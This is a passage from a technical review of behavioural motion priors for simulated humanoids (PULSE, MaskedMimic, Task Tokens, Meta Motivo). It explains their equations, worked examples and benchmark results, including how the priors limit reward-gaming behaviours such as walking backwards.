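| No penalty on jumps between latents | 60.8% | 106.8 | 9.4 |
| Distillation mixed with reinforcement learning | 71.0% | 95.1 | 10.4 |

Having a prior but ignoring it worked worse than having no prior. This is probably because, with a state-dependent prior, the location of the useful latents changes as the body moves, so a policy that always searches around zero often searches the wrong region.

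These results provide little evidence about gaming, because the training reward compared the whole body with a recording. A policy that scored well was doing what its designers wanted, and the failures in the table are failures of skill. The ablations report tracking success instead of return, and their results on motion quality are mixed. Removing the prior increased the position error but reduced the acceleration error, the closest of these measures to jitter.

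A policy trained from scratch also reached 93.4% on this task, with a smaller position error of 80.4 millimetres. PULSE learned faster but was sometimes less precise in exchange for stability, which made it slightly worse at the intended goal.

### Simple rewards and human-like solutions

Four other tasks did not specify how the humanoid should move. It had to run at a given speed, reach a point with its right hand, knock over a target, or follow a path across stairs, slopes and obstacles. PULSE earned a higher normalised return than ASE, CALM or training from scratch on all four. In ASE's experiments, training from scratch had scored higher than ASE on four tasks out of five. PULSE's result suggests that a broad enough prior need not reduce return, at least on rewards like these.

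The comparison with the older embeddings is less reliable. Luo and colleagues retrained ASE and CALM on AMASS with about a billion samples, roughly a tenth of the number originally used to train ASE, whereas training PHC+ alone took about ten billion. They also left out CALM's style reward because their tasks specified no style.

Training from scratch came closest to PULSE in return but could produce unnatural behaviour. *SMPLOlympics* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same contrast in simulated sports. In high jump, javelin, golf and hurdling, policies trained with PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) or with the AMP discriminator moved in inhuman ways, while policies using PULSE learned human-like techniques. The high jumper using PULSE discovered the Fosbury flop, in which an athlete clears the bar backwards, although its reward depended only on the height of the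 jump and the distance to a point behind the bar.

These sports results are qualitative, and the designers had blocked some shortcuts with hand-written rules. High-jump training stopped if the humanoid touched the bar or failed to pass it. The penalty-kick task rewarded moving the ball towards a target in the goal and penalised dribbling. A motion prior would do little to discourage dribbling, which is as natural as running into the target in ASE's Strike task. The PULSE version of Strike kept ASE's rule against running into the target, with the right hand in place of the sword.

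### A barrier around the prior

Later projects have reused PULSE for harder tasks. *Emergent Active Perception and Dexterity of Simulated Humanoids from Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version called PULSE-X as the motion prior for humanoids that learn from simulated vision. The clearest account of what can go wrong comes from work on a tennis-playing robot.

In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded five hours of strokes and footwork from five amateur players. The recordings showed how people step and swing but not how to combine those movements to reach a ball. The team distilled a tracker as in PULSE, then trained a high-level policy to return balls. A real Unitree G1 humanoid robot running the policy sustained rallies with human players.

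Zhang and colleagues warn that a high-level policy can easily exploit such a latent space by switching between latents, as in ASE. For example, it might alternate between kinds of step while running and still hit the ball. That would be gaming, since these designers also wanted natural movement. They also warn that a policy with unlimited offsets can pick latents far from the prior's mean, which the decoder turns into poor movement.

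Their remedy, the latent action barrier, puts a hard limit on the offset:

$$a_t = \mathcal{D}\left(s_t,\; \mu^p(s_t) + \lambda\,\sigma^p(s_t)\tanh(z_t)\right)$$

Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, each dimension of the latent stays within $\lambda$ standard deviations of the prior's mean, however large the policy's output. The limit is tighter in states where the recorded movements varied less. With 32 dimensions, as in PULSE, the corners of the permitted box lie about $5.7\lambda$ standard deviations from the mean. A typical random sample from the prior is also about 5.7 standard deviations away, so $\lambda = 1$ would still leave the policy plenty of variety.

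The barrier restricts each latent separately, so a policy that chooses 50 latents a second can still jump from one side of the box to the other from one latent to the next. Zhang and colleagues discourage this by penalising rapidly changing commands and jerky joint motion. Most of the 25 terms in their reward concern how the robot moves rather than what happens to the ball. These terms include a reward for keeping the pelvis facing forward and a heavy penalty for violating the required stroke style.

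The prior deliberately does not constrain the robot's right wrist, because motion capture recorded the players' wrists too imprecisely for tennis. The high-level policy controls that joint directly, and four further penalties limit the wrist's corrections, torque and jerkiness.

### MaskedMimic and the extra token

MaskedMimic distils a tracker into a controller that accepts instructions of several kinds. Tessler, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MaskedMimic*, trained it by hiding parts of each target motion. The controller might receive only the future position of one hand, a line of text or the location of a chair, and it had to reproduce the commands of a teacher that could see the whole motion. Its objective resembles PULSE's, with the difference that the prior also receives the partial goal:

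$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathcal{D}(a \mid s, z) - \alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\mathcal{E}(z \mid s, g^{\text{full}})\,\|\,\rho(z \mid s, g^{\text{partial}})\right)\right]$$

Here $a$ is the teacher's command, $\rho$ is the prior, $g^{\text{full}}$ is the complete target and $g^{\text{partial}}$ is what remains after masking. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$, used only during training, adds an offset to the prior's mean. If a user specifies a position for the right hand, the controller produces a movement similar to those people in the data made when their hands went to such a position. The data thus determine whatever the user leaves unspecified, and there is no reward to game because the user doesn't supply one.

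On the virtual-reality task, MaskedMimic succeeded on 98.1% of unseen motions without task-specific training, compared with 93.4% for PULSE. But some tasks are hard to express as goals. For example, it is easy to reward a controller for knocking an object over, but hard to specify where each hand should be at each moment.

*Task Tokens* (Vainshtein, Rimon and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds rewards to a frozen MaskedMimic. The model's prior is a transformer, a network that processes a list of vectors called tokens, with separate tokens for inputs such as the current state, a text command and a target pose. Task Tokens adds one more token, a vector of 512 numbers. A small network, the task encoder, computes it at every step from the body's pose and a description of the task. For steering, that description is five numbers: two for the direction of travel, two for the direction to face and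 one for the speed. PPO adjusts the task encoder to increase the reward. The learning signal passes back through MaskedMimic without changing its weights.

Vainshtein and colleagues report that the task encoder has about 200,000 parameters, compared with 9.3 million for a PULSE task policy and 25 million for fine-tuning all of MaskedMimic. That count fits an encoder with two hidden layers of 256 units. The encoder they describe for their main results has three layers of 512 units and would have nearly 800,000 parameters, still a small fraction of the count for either alternative.

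Freezing MaskedMimic's weights does not by itself confine its behaviour to what the recordings contain. The model learned to respond to tokens that came from real poses, texts and objects, but the task encoder can output any vector of the right length, including vectors unlike any the model received in training. Vainshtein and colleagues do not penalise such vectors.

### Success, naturalness and walking backwards

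Vainshtein and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks. Reach required the right hand to come within 20 centimetres of a point. Direction required movement in a given direction at a speed within 20% of the target. Steering also required the body to face within 45 degrees of a separately chosen direction. Strike required the target to fall over, and Long Jump required a leap of more than 1.5 metres after a 20-metre run. In a separate study, 96 people saw three clips at a time and picked the most human-like. The last two columns give Task Tokens' share of the choices that went to either it or the named alternative.

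| Task | Success: Task Tokens | Success: MaskedMimic fully fine-tuned | Success: PULSE | Success: from scratch | Preferred to fine-tuned | Preferred to PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 94.9% | 93.7% | 84.0% | 89.9% | 85% | 36% |
| Direction | 99.3% | 99.1% | 97.6% | 97.7% | 99% | 15% |
| Steering | 88.7% | 87.4% | 40.7% | 32.6% | 90% | 46% |
| Long Jump | 99.8% | 47.4% | 99.4% | 61.9% | 94% | 39% |
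| Strike | 76.6% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 81.4% | 85% | 24% |

The comparison with full fine-tuning is the most informative, because both methods start from the same model and are trained on the same rewards. Their success rates on Direction are almost identical, yet nearly every rater who chose between them found Task Tokens more human-like. Fine-tuning on the reward overwrites the prior, and the success rate doesn't measure that loss. Task Tokens also received target poses as prompts on the first three tasks, but it kept a clear lead when the fine-tuned model received them too.

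PULSE looked more human than Task Tokens on every task, though only narrowly on Steering. Vainshtein and colleagues think this is probably because PULSE keeps the task policy closer to its prior, and they suggest adding a similar constraint to Task Tokens. Shorter training may also have contributed, since it gave the policies less opportunity to drift from the prior. Vainshtein and colleagues trained PULSE for 120 million frames per task, whereas Luo and colleagues had used about two billion samples for similar tasks. The shorter training may also have lowered PULSE's success rates.

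Given target poses and no reward, MaskedMimic succeeded on 24.8% of Reach trials and 3.8% of Steering trials. These are ordinary failures rather than reward gaming, and the success rates depend heavily on the test. The MaskedMimic paper reported 88.7% and 97.8% on its own versions of the two tasks, with an average reaching error of 20.3 centimetres, just outside the limit that Vainshtein and colleagues set.

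In an out-of-distribution test on the Steering task, Task Tokens performed better than the other methods when ground friction was 0.4 times normal or gravity was 1.5 times normal. Full fine-tuning made MaskedMimic less robust to high gravity. These results show that freezing the model preserved its ability to balance. The reward stayed the same throughout, so the test doesn't address reward gaming.

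The clearest gaming occurred on Direction, where the reward ignores which way the humanoid faces. Policies trained on it often learned to walk backwards. They earned a high reward and counted as successful, because the success measure also ignored facing direction. Keeping the movement human-like did not prevent this, since people can walk backwards too. On Strike, some policies backed up to the target and then spun in circles until a hand hit it. Vainshtein and colleagues call this a "whirlwind" motion and treat it as unwanted, although a target that falls this way still counts as knocked down.

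They corrected both behaviours with prompts, without changing either reward. For Direction, the prompts specified the head's height and the direction it should face, and training then converged on upright forward walking. For Strike, a simple rule prompted the humanoid to face the target as it approached, then switched to the text "a person performs a kick" once it was close. The frozen model could still follow these prompts, whereas full fine-tuning had damaged that ability. The designers had to recognise the unwanted behaviour before they could write a prompt against it. PULSE cannot accept such prompts, so its users would have to add terms to the reward, as Zhang and colleagues did to keep their tennis player facing forward.

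## Meta Motivo: how a reward becomes a policy

ASE, PULSE and Task Tokens train a new network by trial and error for each reward. Meta Motivo replaces that training with an average over stored states, which takes about ten seconds. Its pretraining method is FB-CPR, short for forward-backward representations with conditional policy regularisation. The forward-backward representations let the model compute a latent directly from a reward, and the regularisation is the behavioural prior.

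### Predicting where a policy will go

The successor measure gives the same kind of information as the occupancy measure, but for one particular starting point. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$, the successor measure of a state $s'$ is

$$M^{\pi}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s, a, \pi)$$

This is the discounted number of future steps that the agent will spend in $s'$. Tirinzoni and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.98$, so the values for all states add up to $1 + 0.98 + 0.98^2 + \cdots = 50$. (A humanoid's states are continuous, so in practice the sums over states become integrals.)

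The value of an action, written $Q$, is the discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking it. It follows directly from the successor measure:

$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s')$$

The reward $r$ appears only in the last factor. $M^{\pi}$ contains everything about the body, the physics and the policy's behaviour, and an agent can learn it before anyone has written a reward.

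A table of $M^{\pi}$ would need an entry for every combination of a starting state, an action and a future state, and a single state of this humanoid consists of 358 numbers. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, therefore approximate it with two much smaller objects:

$$M^{\pi}(s' \mid s,a) \approx F(s,a)^{\top} B(s')\, \rho(s')$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data, and $F$ and $B$ are neural networks that each output a vector of $d$ numbers. The forward vector $F(s,a)$ summarises where the policy will go after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The backward vector $B(s')$ summarises how the agent can get to $s'$. Their dot product is large when the policy will visit $s'$ much more often than $s'$ appears in the data.

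Putting this approximation into the formula for the value gives

$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) \approx \sum_{s'} F(s,a)^{\top} B(s')\,\rho(s')\,r(s') = F(s,a)^{\top} z, \qquad z = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}\left[B(s')\,r(s')\right]$$

$F(s,a)$ does not depend on $s'$, so it moves outside the sum. The remaining sum is $z$, the average of $B$ over the states in the data, with each state weighted by its reward. The value of an action on any reward is then the dot product of $F(s,a)$ and $z$.

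### From scoring one policy to choosing among many

That derivation only scores a fixed policy. To find a good policy for each reward, Touati and Ollivier feed the latent into the forward network as well, and define a whole family of policies by

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$$

Suppose the factorisation holds exactly for every policy in the family, and a user computes $z$ from a reward. Then $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$ is the true value of each action under $\pi_z$ for that reward. In every state, $\pi_z$ takes the action with the highest value, so by a standard result in reinforcement learning it is optimal for that reward. The same vector $z$ therefore describes the reward and selects an optimal policy for it.

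Zero-shot reward inference needs nothing more than this average. Given $n$ stored states, the user evaluates the reward on each one and computes

$$z_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$$

Other kinds of prompt use the same space. For a goal pose $g$, the latent is simply $B(g)$.

### An inference by hand

Suppose that a humanoid has only three states, all equally common in the data, and that $d = 2$. Standing has $B = (1, 0)$, walking has $B = (0.6, 0.8)$ and running has $B = (0, 1)$. A user who wants speed gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Then

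$$z = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[0\cdot(1,0) + 1\cdot(0.6,0.8) + 2\cdot(0,1)\right] = (0.2,\ 0.93)$$

This vector points in nearly the same direction as $B$ for running. Meta Motivo also rescales every latent to length $\sqrt{d}$, which here gives $(0.30, 1.38)$. Rescaling doesn't change any decisions, because it multiplies every action's value by the same number.

Now suppose the humanoid is walking and can either speed up or slow down. The table below gives the forward vector for each action. Its middle columns follow from $F^{\top}B\rho$, with $\rho = 1/3$ for each state.

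| Action | $F$ | Future steps standing | Walking | Running | Value from the steps | $F^{\top}z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | (15, 70) | 5.0 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Slow down | (60, 30) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The "value from the steps" column multiplies each number of steps by its reward and sums the results. The last column gives the same answer using only $F$ and the unscaled $z$, and the humanoid speeds up.

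### Learning without rewards

The networks learn from the fact that the successor measure must be consistent from one step to the next. The discounted time that the agent will spend in some state $s^+$ equals the chance of being there on the next step, plus $\gamma$ times the time it will spend there after that. FB-CPR turns this into the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FB}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s^+) - \gamma\,\bar F(s',a',z)^{\top}\bar B(s^+)\right)^2\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\right]$$

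where $(s, a, s')$ is a step the agent has taken, $a'$ is the action $\pi_z$ would take next, and $s^+$ is an unrelated state from the data. The bars mark copies of the networks that the loss does not adjust. The squared term keeps successive predictions consistent, and the last term raises the prediction for the state that actually came next. Another loss keeps the components of $B$ from duplicating one another.

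This training is circular because $F$ predicts what $\pi_z$ will do and $\pi_z$ uses $F$ to pick its actions. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, found that the usual proof of convergence fails for this loop, so it is unclear whether training converges to the right answer. They propose learning $F$ and $B$ for a single fixed policy instead.

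The method is also hard to apply to a humanoid in practice, because it gives almost no preference for one behaviour over another and random joint commands rarely produce anything except a fall. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained the forward-backward part alone, with the humanoid gathering its own experience, it learned little beyond roughly standing up. The motion prior is therefore also the main source of useful experience.

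### Placing recordings in the same space

The recordings have no latents attached, so FB-CPR has to decide which of its policies each one should correspond to. It gives a motion $\tau$ with states $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ the latent

$$z_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(s_i)$$

This is a special case of reward inference. If each state's reward is proportional to how often the state appears in the motion relative to the training data, the reward's latent is exactly this average. In the three-state example, a clip that is half walking and half running gets the latent $(0.3, 0.9)$, close to the $(0.2, 0.93)$ of the user's reward for speed. In training, each embedded piece of motion lasts eight steps, or about a quarter of a second.

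CALM needed a separate encoder to turn clips into latents. FB-CPR reuses $B$ for this, so clips, goals and rewards share one latent space. Tirinzoni and colleagues mapped this space for five kinds of movement, including crawling and headstands, and found that the latent of a matching reward lay among the latents of the clips.

### How the discriminator becomes a critic

The regulariser compares two collections of pairs, each consisting of a state and a latent. The policy's pairs come from drawing a latent, running $\pi_z$ and noting the states it visits. The dataset's pairs come from drawing a motion and attaching its latent to each of its states. If the two distributions, $p_\pi(s,z)$ and $p_{\mathcal M}(s,z)$, were identical, the policy for a clip's latent would visit that clip's states about as often as the clip does. FB-CPR penalises the difference between them:

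$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_{\mathcal M}) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,z)\sim p_\pi}\left[\log\frac{p_\pi(s,z)}{p_{\mathcal M}(s,z)}\right]$$

The average is over states the policy visits, so training the policy to maximize $\log(p_{\mathcal M}/p_\pi)$ as a reward can reduce the divergence.

Nobody knows these two probabilities, but a discriminator $D(s,z)$, trained much as in ASE, can estimate their ratio. The best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\mathcal M}/(p_{\mathcal M}+p_\pi)$, and rearranging this gives

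$$\log\frac{p_{\mathcal M}(s,z)}{p_\pi(s,z)} = \log\frac{D(s,z)}{1-D(s,z)}$$

The reward is 0 when $D = 0.5$, about 2.2 when $D = 0.9$ and about −2.2 when $D = 0.1$. It therefore penalises movement that looks artificial, whereas ASE's style reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative. As in CALM, the discriminator also receives the latent, so lifelike movement that doesn't match the latent counts as fake.

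An action that looks harmless now may lead to an unnatural fall a second later. FB-CPR therefore trains a critic, $Q_D(s,a,z)$, to predict the discounted sum of these log-ratio rewards after each action. Meta lists five networks in the largest version of its released model: $F$, $B$, the discriminator, this critic and the actor (the policy). Together they have 288 million parameters.

### What the coefficient alpha does

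Joint commands are continuous, so the humanoid cannot compare every possible action to find the best one. The actor instead learns to output good actions by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)^{\top}z + \alpha\, Q_D(s,a,z)\right]$$

The first term favours actions that earn the reward $z$ represents, and the second favours actions that lead to states like those in the recordings. Tirinzoni and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01.

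Two details make this prior stronger than it looks. First, the algorithm multiplies $\alpha$ by the average size of $F^{\top}z$ in each training batch, so one unit of $Q_D$ is always worth 1% of a typical task value. Second, $Q_D$ sums the log-ratio over many future steps, so a lasting drop of 0.1 in the log-ratio lowers $Q_D$ by $0.1 \times 50 = 5$, enough to cancel a 5% gain in task value. A drop of 0.1 in the log-ratio means the odds that a state came from the recordings fall by only about a tenth.

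The penalty for a brief lapse is much smaller. A single step at $D = 0.1$ instead of 0.5 lowers $Q_D$ by 2.2, which a 2.2% gain in task value would offset. The penalty therefore discourages several seconds of sliding along the ground far more than one odd lunge that earns a large reward.

### Which latents the policy practises

Training has to cover latents that users might later request, but nobody knows what those will be. FB-CPR draws its latents from a mixture of three sources:

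| Source of the latent | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded pieces of recorded motion | 60% | Reproduce the recordings and give the discriminator harder fakes to detect |
| $B(s)$ for a state from the humanoid's own experience | 20% | Learn to reach particular poses |
| Random points on the sphere | 20% | Cover the remaining tasks |

While gathering experience, the humanoid keeps each latent for 150 steps, or five seconds. Training lasts 30 million steps, or under twelve days of simulated time, compared with about ten years for ASE.

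This mixture makes the prior uneven. The discriminator's genuine examples are all paired with the latents of recorded clips. For a latent far from any clip, an ideal discriminator would reject every state, so its output would not steer the policy toward one state over another. A real network will extrapolate from nearby clips, perhaps sensibly, but there are no recordings to check the result against. The prior is therefore likely to be least reliable for rewards for unusual behaviour.

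### Three filters on a reward

A supplied reward passes through three filters before it affects the humanoid's movement. The stored states determine which parts of the reward count, the finite dimension of $z$ limits what the latent can represent, and the training penalty changes how the policy acts on the latent. Each filter can block an exploit, but it can also block a legitimate request.

Suppose the three-state humanoid can also dive along the floor, $B$ for diving is $(-0.6, 0.8)$, and a badly written reward function gives 10 for it. If the stored states include no dive, $z$ stays at $(0.2, 0.93)$. If they include one dive and the other three states, $z$ becomes $(-1.35, 2.7)$, which points almost straight at diving. The humanoid can exploit the reward in both cases, but the inference finds the exploit only when a dive is stored.

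If the user gives diving a reward of −10 because the humanoid must never do it, but the store holds no dives, the penalty also adds nothing.

Meta Motivo estimates $z$ from 100,000 states drawn from the humanoid's own training experience, using a variant of the average that gives more weight to high-reward states. The policies that gathered this experience were already trained with the motion prior, so movements that the discriminator rejected are probably rare in it. If a state occurs once in a million steps, a sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it. Two inferences from the same reward could then differ just because only one of the samples included that state.

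A user could add missing states by hand, but this would change the distribution of states used in the average, and Touati and Ollivier's guarantee requires that distribution to be the one that trained $F$ and $B$. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) describes an exception for the minority of rewards that are exact weighted sums of the learned features. For these rewards, fitting the weights by regression gives the same latent regardless of the distribution of states.

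Some parts of a reward are lost whichever states the store holds. In Meta Motivo, $B$ receives only the state, so the latent cannot represent a penalty on joint commands. Tirinzoni and colleagues include such a penalty in several test rewards to prevent rapid, unnatural movement, but because the latent omits it, they rely entirely on the regularised pretraining for this. *BeJEPA* (2026), a later humanoid model, adds another critic during pretraining for physical penalties, including those on torque, joint limits and slipping feet.

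**The finite dimension of z.** A latent with $d$ numbers cannot distinguish all possible rewards. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the reward that a latent actually stands for:

$$R_z(s) = B(s)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\left[BB^{\top}\right]^{-1} z$$

This is the closest fit to the supplied reward that the features in $B$ allow. For $z = (0.2, 0.93)$, before rescaling, it gives:

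| State | Supplied reward | Reward that $z$ stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0 | −0.18 |
| Walk | 1 | 1.30 |
| Run | 2 | 1.76 |
| Dive (not stored) | 10 | 1.52 |

The fit preserves the order of the three stored states but understates how much better running is than walking. Diving gets a reward of 1.52 only because its $B$ resembles those of walking and running. A state left out of the store can therefore still have value for the humanoid, because the latent assigns it a value based on its resemblance to stored states.

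Some nonzero rewards give $z = 0$. Suppose the user wants the humanoid to stand or run but never walk, and sets rewards of 3 for standing, −5 for walking and 4 for running. The contributions cancel exactly, so $z = (0, 0)$. As Touati and Ollivier acknowledge, their method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. With real data the contributions would rarely cancel exactly, and rescaling would then magnify the small remainder to full length, so the humanoid's behaviour might be determined by little more than sampling noise.

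Meta Motivo uses 256 dimensions, which Tirinzoni and colleagues chose because smaller spaces missed the hardest movements and a larger one made training unstable. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact factorisation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, so no finite number is enough for a continuous body. With fewer dimensions, there are always some rewards for which the predicted optimal values are arbitrarily far off. Touati and Ollivier give a more encouraging bound for rewards that the model handles well. If the average error in the factorisation is $\varepsilon$, the policy loses at most $3\varepsilon$ times the highest conceivable return.

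The losses tend to affect fine detail. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) notes that the projection can remove spatial precision and blur short-term rewards, and proposes features that adapt to a first, coarse estimate of the task. Blurring could hide an exploit that depends on one exact joint angle, but it could equally hide a precise request, such as the test task of holding the hands between 1.4 and 1.6 metres above the ground.

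**The training penalty.** This filter leaves $z$ unchanged and acts on the policy. $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$ still estimates the reward $\pi_z$ will collect, because the derivation holds for any policy. But the actor now maximises a mixture of task value and resemblance to the recordings, so the argument that $\pi_z$ is optimal for the reward no longer applies. The policy may avoid an action even when its estimated reward is higher.

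The penalty can block a slide on hooked legs, but it can also block a useful crawl, and Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the model struggles with movement on the ground. It does little to prevent exploits that consist of ordinary behaviour.

Before running the policy, a user can check for some of these problems by computing $R_z$ for a few important states and comparing it with the reward they meant to give. The comparison shows a missing dive or a blurred hand position, but not the effect of the training penalty, which appears only when the policy runs.

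The user can also do little to correct the penalty. Pretraining fixes $\alpha$ for every later reward, whereas ASE's designers could choose the weight of the style term each time they trained a high-level policy. Multiplying the reward by 100 does not help, because rescaling $z$ removes the factor. Someone who wants a strong prior for walking and a weak one for handstands would need two pretrained models. *P-BFM* (2026), another humanoid model, also fixes the weight on the discriminator's critic, at 0.01.

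## Meta Motivo: what the prior gains and what it costs

Every user of Meta Motivo gets the same prior at the same strength. To measure how much this hurts performance, Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the model on 45 rewards not used in its training and on 50 poses to reach. They compared it with TD3 agents, each trained for a single reward or pose.

### The tests and the overall scores

Each test lasts 300 steps, or ten seconds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return is 300. The humanoid starts either in a pose from the recordings or in the middle of a fall, in which case it has to recover first. The simulator limits the range and strength of the humanoid's joints, which rules out some contortions whether or not a method uses a prior.

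Most of the 45 rewards are fairly precise. A locomotion reward, for example, requires a speed close to a target, a set direction and a minimum head height, and penalises strong joint commands.

Each TD3 agent trained on a single task for 30 million steps, as many as Meta Motivo's entire pretraining. Like Meta Motivo, it started most training episodes from recorded poses, but it was not rewarded for moving like a human. Tirinzoni and colleagues report the best of five runs for TD3 and the average of five for Meta Motivo, which slightly favours TD3.

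| Method | Average return | Normalised return | Poses reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, one agent per task | 249.7 | 1.00 | 98% |
| Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | 179.9 | 0.72 | 66% |
| MPPI planner with the real simulator | 178.5 | 0.72 | 73% |
| Meta Motivo, base model (25 million) | 151.7 | 0.61 | 48% |
| ASE | 105.7 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Diffuser | 85.3 | 0.33 | 14% |
| Forward-backward training without the prior | 24.5 | 0.10 | 0% |
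| Goal-TD3, one agent for all poses | – | – | 44% |
| CALM | – | – | 4% |

MPPI has no motion prior. It repeatedly samples short sequences of joint commands, tries them in the simulator and keeps the best, so it needs at least 30 minutes for a ten-second episode. Meta Motivo needs about 12 seconds, including the time to infer its latent. Diffuser generates its plans with a diffusion model and takes about five hours. Two other planners, which used learned models instead of the simulator, achieved at most 5% of TD3's return on a set of standing and walking tasks.

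ASE's 0.41 comes from using a single latent inferred from the reward, as in Meta Motivo. Its results in character animation came from training a high-level policy on each task, so the two are not comparable. CALM and Goal-TD3 cannot take a reward as input, so they appear only in the pose tests.

The base model's median normalised return was 0.73, but its average was 0.61 because it did badly on a minority of tasks. It was better at imitation, tracking 83% of the test motions, compared with 94% for a tracker trained separately on each motion.

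### What the raters saw

In the human study, 50 people watched pairs of videos, one of Meta Motivo and one of TD3, for all 45 rewards and 50 poses. The videos appeared in random order without labels. For each video, raters judged whether the humanoid had achieved the goal, which they saw as a sentence (such as "standing with left hand low and right hand high") or as a picture of the pose. They then chose which of the two looked more human-like, or answered "both" or "neither".

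On the reward tasks, raters judged Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. They judged the two about equally successful, even though Meta Motivo earned 61% of TD3's return.

This suggests that much of the missing return had little to do with the intended goals. Some of it may have been lost because natural movement takes longer. If getting up like a person takes two seconds longer than throwing the body upright, the humanoid loses a fifth of its possible return, but a viewer would still count the attempt as a success. Raters may also have overlooked real errors. A wrist ten centimetres above the permitted range earns much less reward, but few people would notice it in a video.

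On the pose tasks, raters judged Meta Motivo more human-like in 69% of cases and TD3 in 6%, and called them equal in 20%. Their ratings of success were 6% higher than the automatic measure for Meta Motivo and 11% lower for TD3. Tirinzoni and colleagues report in their main text that raters found TD3 more successful, but in an appendix they report that it was Meta Motivo. The main text is more plausible, because TD3 scored 98% on the automatic measure and Meta Motivo scored 48%.

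TD3 tended to reach its poses faster, but with worse movement quality. Its lower ratings could mean that it satisfied the distance measure without adopting the pose properly, which would be gaming. Raters may also have marked it down for moving awkwardly into the right pose. A single yes-or-no question about success cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Rewards that leave most of the behaviour open

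Tirinzoni and colleagues also wrote a few deliberately vague rewards, modelled on how a person might describe a movement. One is the running reward, which depends only on speed. Another, for walking with the left hand up, asks for a speed between 1 and 1.2 metres per second and a left wrist more than 1.2 metres above the ground. The most complex describes standing with the right foot up:

$$r = \mathbb{I}[\text{up} > 0.9]\;\mathbb{I}[z_{\text{head}} > 1.4]\;\exp\left(-\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}\right)\;\mathbb{I}[z_{\text{right ankle}} > \beta]$$

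Each $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first requires an upright body, the second a head at least 1.4 metres high, and the last an ankle above the height $\beta$. The exponential only mildly favours standing still, since a humanoid drifting at half a metre per second still earns 0.61. The formula doesn't specify what the arms or the other leg should do, or how the body should balance.

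TD3 behaved in completely unnatural ways on these rewards, and ASE could not solve all of them. Meta Motivo ran forwards, walked with its hand up and stood on one leg much as a person would. It also raised its foot higher for $\beta$ = 1.2 metres than for $\beta$ = 0.5 metres, although the higher position satisfies both rewards. Tirinzoni and colleagues describe this as finding the "simplest" policy for the task.

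The way Meta Motivo infers its latent probably explains part of this. When every state earns either 0 or 1, the latent is the average of the backward vectors $B(s)$ over the stored states that earn 1, rescaled to a fixed length. Those states come from the model's own training experience. If most of its fast movement was ordinary forward running, the latent for "move fast" will point towards forward running, even before the penalty in the actor applies. Likewise, in most stored states with an ankle above half a metre, the ankle is probably only moderately raised. The prior therefore affects the stored experience as well as the policies.

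It also means the model defaults to whatever is most common in that experience when a reward is vague. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute the forward running to the data, in which most runs go forwards. That default would be wrong for someone who wanted a backward run but forgot to specify the direction. The evidence here is also qualitative, consisting of example clips without success rates or ratings.

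Tirinzoni and colleagues created combined tasks by pairing walking forwards with each of nine arm positions and rewarding a weighted average of the two goals. The goals conflict because the arm reward also favours standing still. Meta Motivo achieved 0.74 of TD3's return on average, compared with 0.64 for ASE, 0.65 for Diffuser and 0.81 for the MPPI planner. About 98% of raters found Meta Motivo more natural than TD3.

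When the task was to hold both arms at middle height, ASE held them too high and scored 0.34, while Meta Motivo scored 0.78. When the task was to hold both arms above the head, ASE scored 0.81, close to Meta Motivo's 0.87. Both models have a motion prior, so resemblance to human movement can't explain the difference at middle height.

### Where the cost falls

The average return hides large differences between types of task. The table gives each method's return as a share of TD3's.

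| Type of task | Tasks | TD3's return | Meta Motivo | ASE | Diffuser | MPPI planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 274 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Upright locomotion | 8 | 251 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| Sitting, lying, crouching, splits | 6 | 275 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Low locomotion | 4 | 271 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 267 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
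| Crawling | 8 | 211 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Rotation | 6 | 252 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Jumping | 1 | 91 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
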